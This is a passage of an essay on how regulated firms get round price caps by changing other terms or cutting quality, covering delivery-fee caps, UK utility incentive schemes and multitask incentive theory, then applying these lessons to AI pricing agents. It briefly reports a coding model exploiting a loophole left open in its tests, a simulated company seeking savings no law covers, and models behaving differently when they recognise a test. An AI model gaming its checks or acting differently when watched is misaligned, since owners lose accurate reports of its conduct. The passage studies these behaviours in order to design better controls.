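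Competition may explain why the two card laws had different results, since banks seem to have competed harder for account holders than for card borrowers. But it doesn't obviously explain why DoorDash recovered roughly three times as large a share of its lost commission as Uber Eats, when the two competed in the same cities. It also doesn't obviously explain why two store-card lenders raised interest rates ahead of the 2024 late-fee rule, in a market that had shown no such response after 2010.

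The *cost of changing another term* explains the timing and form of a response better than its size. DoorDash could raise a fee by changing a number in its software, and did so almost immediately. San Francisco landlords needed permits, builders and buyers, so their response took years, and they converted buildings where rebuilding was difficult. Yet the landlords' slow response removed many homes from the rental market, while DoorDash's quick one recovered less than half of its lost commission. The cost explains the coding model's response better, because the model had already learned the third loophole and could switch to it easily.

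If a rule covers something, a seller has more reason to change it when a third party can't easily verify it. The fall in quality under American wartime price controls fits this pattern. Delivery fees are an exception. Anyone can read them on a receipt, but the platforms raised them openly because the commission caps didn't apply to fees charged to diners.

*Breadth* fits the most cases, if it means the number of terms a rule covers rather than the number of products. Wartime controls covered most American retail prices, and sellers changed quality instead. Chicago's cap covered every charge to restaurants, so DoorDash charged diners. The CARD Act limited two kinds of penalty and restricted rate increases on existing balances, and researchers found no offset. When researchers graded the coding model on complete tests, its exploits fell to 3% of solutions. Argentina fits less well, because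 its scheme covered few products and only their prices, but the listed goods stayed on sale. Firms had negotiated those prices, so they probably had less to recover.

These cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors that often occur together. The CARD Act was broad, limited fees that few customers noticed, and applied to a market where competition seems to have been weak, so any of these could account for the result.

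The size of the fees may matter as well. Huang and Xiao ran their car rental market in seven versions, changing who played each role and who set the fees. They ranked the versions by how much renters without assistants had been paying in fees, and again by how much those renters' spending changed once other people had assistants. The two rankings nearly matched, with a correlation of about 0.9. Unassisted renters spent $3.60 a day more in a version where they had been paying $12.70 in fees, and $4.70 less in one of the three versions with the lowest fees. In the other five versions, the change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

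### Total prices, minimum standards and duties to supply

A total-price rule stops sellers from hiding a mandatory fee until checkout, and the FTC expected it to cost home-share hosts little. But sellers can still change the price and quality. Huang and Xiao cite two studies from 2026 as evidence that such rules shift fee revenue without eliminating it. They also cite a field experiment in which a shopping tool that displayed total prices removed most of the overcharge from drip pricing for its users. Such a tool needs no new law, but it helps only the people who use it.

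A minimum standard limits how far a seller can cut quality. Britain's electricity network companies must meet set standards when they connect customers, and pay compensation when they miss them. *Annual report* (2026), from the energy regulator Ofgem, puts these payments at £1.5 million in 2024–25, down from £2.0 million the year before. UK Power Networks missed the standards in 0.02% of cases, while Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN) missed them in 3.23%. In SSEN's southern region the failure rate rose slightly, from 4.03% to 4.11%, so compensation did not guarantee better service. Companies also have to record every case, and the standards don't reward a company that already meets them for improving further.

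A duty to supply prevents a seller from withdrawing the product, but somebody has to cover any losses. Hungary made shops stock food that they had to sell below cost, and the EU's highest court ruled the scheme unlawful. English water companies can't stop serving a town that becomes unprofitable. According to its *Ofwat undertakings*, South East Water agreed in July 2026 to a £30.5 million redress package after supply interruptions and licence breaches. The package replaced a proposed fine of £22.5 million and includes £13 million of further investment in resilience.

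One of South East Water's breaches was its failure to keep the two investment-grade credit ratings its licence requires. *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that 10 of 16 water companies did not earn enough in 2023–24 to cover their interest payments. If a company becomes insolvent, the government can charge customers for the cost of keeping it running when the money can't be recovered elsewhere.

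### Revenue that depends on service quality

British utility regulators also try to make good service profitable. They set the revenue a company may collect over five years, then raise or lower it according to measured quality. In the earlier worked example, a monopolist under a cap of 50 gained about 50 and lost about 20 when it cut quality by one point from 20. If the regulator reduced the monopolist's revenue by 30 for every point below 20, the monopolist would keep quality at 20. The regulator would need to measure quality and know the right penalty, which depends on the monopolist's costs and on what quality is worth to buyers.

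Ofgem's current scheme for electricity networks began in 2023. It measures interruptions by how many customers lose power and for how long, and also covers several other services. The table shows the total rewards and penalties for the 14 network companies over the scheme's first two years.

| What Ofgem measures | Net reward or penalty, 2023–25 (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Interruptions | −50.9 |
| Speed of small connections | +14.8 |
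| Service on major connections | −0.7 |
| Customer satisfaction | +15.6 |
| Handling of complaints | −4.5 |
| Help for vulnerable customers | +25.1 |
| Operation of the local grid as a system | +58.1 |
| Total | +57.4 |

The total equals about 0.6% of the companies' planned investment over two years. Without the reward for operating the grid, it would be slightly below zero. Ofgem considers the scheme to be working for consumers. Most companies reduced interruptions between the first and second years, even where they missed their targets.

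The results also depend on how Ofgem defines and weights each measure. Every company earned a reward for helping vulnerable customers, even though seven of the 14 missed their target for customer satisfaction with help on low-carbon technology. This was largely because all of them met the most heavily weighted target, for how many eligible people they have registered for extra support. SSEN's southern region received the most complaints per customer but met its complaints target, because the target measures how well a company resolves complaints, not how many it receives. SSEN says its total is high because it logs any concern as a complaint.

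Water companies have faced similar incentives since a 2014 price review by Ofwat, the regulator for England and Wales, with weaker results. The National Audit Office found that in the control period that began in 2020, the median company had improved on six of 12 important measures and got worse on the other six. Ofwat's *Water Company Performance Report 2024-25* records less leakage at most companies and fewer sewer floods inside homes at almost all of them. Pollution incidents rose again in 2024, and customer satisfaction fell to its lowest level since the measure began in 2020–21. The environment department's *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution* (2026) reports that only one company earned the top environmental rating, and that there were six pollution incidents of the most serious kind in 2025.

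Part of the problem may be that the penalties return little to each customer and come at a bad time for companies. BBC's *Water firms told to cut customer bills over poor performance* reports refunds of £157.6 million on 2025–26 bills, less than £10 for most customers. The companies with the worst record on supply interruptions in 2019–20 cut the time customers spent without water by 26% over the next four years, but still paid £129 million in penalties because they missed their targets. The penalties take money from the companies most likely to need to spend more, and Ofwat expects their investors to make up the difference.

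The scheme also takes a lot of work to understand. The final method for the latest price review filled more than 60 documents and about 2,000 pages, and the review took four years from the first published plans to the final decisions. Investors told the National Audit Office that they found the scheme hard to follow and concentrated on financial measures instead.

In 2025 the government introduced a simpler rule, banning bonuses for the bosses of water companies that performed badly. According to Defra's *Water bosses must not be rewarded for failure by another name* (2026), the ban has blocked more than £10 million in bonuses, but some executives' total pay still rose in 2025–26. Ofwat has warned about retention payments and large, unexplained increases in base pay. Nobody has shown how much of the £10 million executives recovered this way. A limit on total pay would cover these payments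 too, though it could make it harder for a failing company to hire a good manager.

### Paying for what can be measured

Adding more measures can make the remaining gaps worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of teachers paid by test scores. A strong bonus encourages teachers to teach the basic skills that the tests cover, but it may draw effort away from curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

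In their simplest model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on the other. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for measured results. People will do some work without a bonus, up to the point where more work becomes unpleasant. If α is zero, the agent has no preference about how to divide those hours and will follow the employer's instructions. If α is above zero, the agent puts every hour into the measured task. So if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best α is zero, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

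When the two tasks are less perfect substitutes, the employer should reduce the bonus but need not remove it. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, the best rate is

α = *M* − *dU*,

where *M* is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, *U* is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each unit added to the measured task. Suppose *M* is 10, *U* is 8 and *d* is one half (invented numbers). The best bonus is 6. If *U* is 20, it is zero. An agent who dislikes risk should get a bonus closer to zero, because measured results also depend on luck.

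A price cap is a strong incentive of this kind, since the firm keeps every pound it saves, including savings on quality that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Farrell and Shapiro's result that a contract fixing the price can be worse than no contract because it weakens the incentive to supply quality. They also cite work by Laffont and Tirole in which concern for quality helps explain *cost-plus contracts*, where the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs. Such a contract removes much of the reason to skimp on quality, but it gives the supplier little reason to avoid waste.

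So a weaker incentive can be better than a strong one supplemented by more targets, but weaker incentives can't necessarily replace prohibitions. In the same paper, an employer should forbid more outside activities when performance is hard to measure, and should give more freedom to a salesperson on commission than to an official on a fixed wage. Another of its solutions is to give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another.

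The British results partly support the theory. Ofgem publishes companies' environmental performance but does not tie revenue to it, and 12 of the 14 network companies missed at least one environmental target in 2024–25. Emissions of sulphur hexafluoride, a greenhouse gas used in switchgear, rose in five of the six groups that own these companies. Most companies improved on interruptions, which do affect revenue, but 11 of the 14 missed their revenue-linked target for minutes without power. Companies set their own environmental targets, and some attributed higher emissions to disposing of old equipment or reporting leaks more fully.

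Water pipes are a clearer example. Ofwat allowed companies enough money to replace 0.4% of water mains a year from 2020, but they replaced 0.14%. At that rate, replacing the whole network would take about 700 years. Regulators had no comprehensive measures of the condition of pipes and other assets. Ofwat reports that most companies did well on the asset-health targets it did set. Companies could do well on those targets while replacing few pipes, because a pipe can age for decades before it bursts.

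In 2026 Ofwat proposed attaching delivery conditions to investments whose benefits its service targets don't capture. Companies had identified no measurable effect of asset-health work on those targets before 2030. The conditions should make it harder for companies to take the money and postpone the work, but they add to the 2,000 pages. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee calls for simpler regulation that also covers storm overflows and wastewater treatment works, which it says are currently ignored. The committee wants a new framework by 2030, though those two aims may conflict.

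### How far the comparison with pricing agents holds

A regulated firm and a pricing agent can both search every action the rules allow. The coding model used the loophole that researchers left open, and the company in the labour-law simulation looked for savings that no law yet covered. So an owner who blocks one of an agent's actions should check how the agent uses the others.

A model may also decline a profitable but harmful option. GPT-5.5 paid every refund in Vending-Bench, although it was told that only its final balance counted. Some managers would do the same, so this doesn't fully distinguish models from firms. But a thousand shops that run the same model would probably behave more alike than landlords do, and changing that model could make them all treat customers better or worse.

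Language models also differ from the perfect optimiser of economic theory in ways unrelated to ethics. In Huang and Xiao's market, the arrival of assistants cost unassisted renters much less when language models played the sellers than when simple programs did, with the same fees at stake. Some of that gap may arise because the renters were also simple programs in the second case. The language models weren't necessarily protecting anyone, since they often ignored a pricing tool that would have dropped the fees sooner.

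The owner has more control over an agent than a government has over a firm. A government usually forbids an action and then tries to detect violations, while an owner can make the action impossible for the agent. For example, software can refuse a fee that isn't on an approved list. An owner can also copy the agent, run one copy with a cap and one without, and compare the results, much as Huang and Xiao compared copies of the same market with and without assistants. However, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The owner also keeps the revenue that the agent recovers, and so has little reason to use this control unless the law makes the owner liable for what the agent does.

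The remedies for firms could apply to agents in the following ways:

- **Total price.** The software checks everything the customer will pay against the cap before it completes a sale, so renaming a charge doesn't help. This is cheap to automate but doesn't protect quality.
- **Minimum standards.** The agent must pay valid refunds and deliver on time, and a separate system checks the records. Someone still has to judge which refunds are valid.
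- **Duty to supply.** The agent can't remove a product or leave it out of stock because of the cap. The owner has to fund any losses, or the agent may run out of money.
- **Quality in the objective.** Poor service lowers the agent's score. The deduction has to be large enough. Sellers in the car rental market lost $8 for a mishandled charge but could collect up to $12 for the add-on. An agent might also learn to discourage complaints instead of preventing their causes.

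Weaker incentives may suit some AI agents better than they suit firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage works because people will do a reasonable job without a bonus, and training may give a model similar habits. An owner could ask an agent to run a shop competently and keep it solvent, instead of telling it to earn as much as possible. Vending-Bench doesn't test this approach, because its instructions make the final balance the only measure of success. The owner would give up some profit, and a model without good habits might run the shop badly.

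Another option is to divide the job between two agents, one that sets prices and answers for revenue and one that handles refunds and complaints with no stake in the balance. Anthropic's shop had two agents, but the second, Seymour, both enforced the margin rule and decided on refunds, and refunds tripled. To resist pressure from both customers and the pricing agent, the refund agent would need its own written standard, and the owner would have to test whether it complies.
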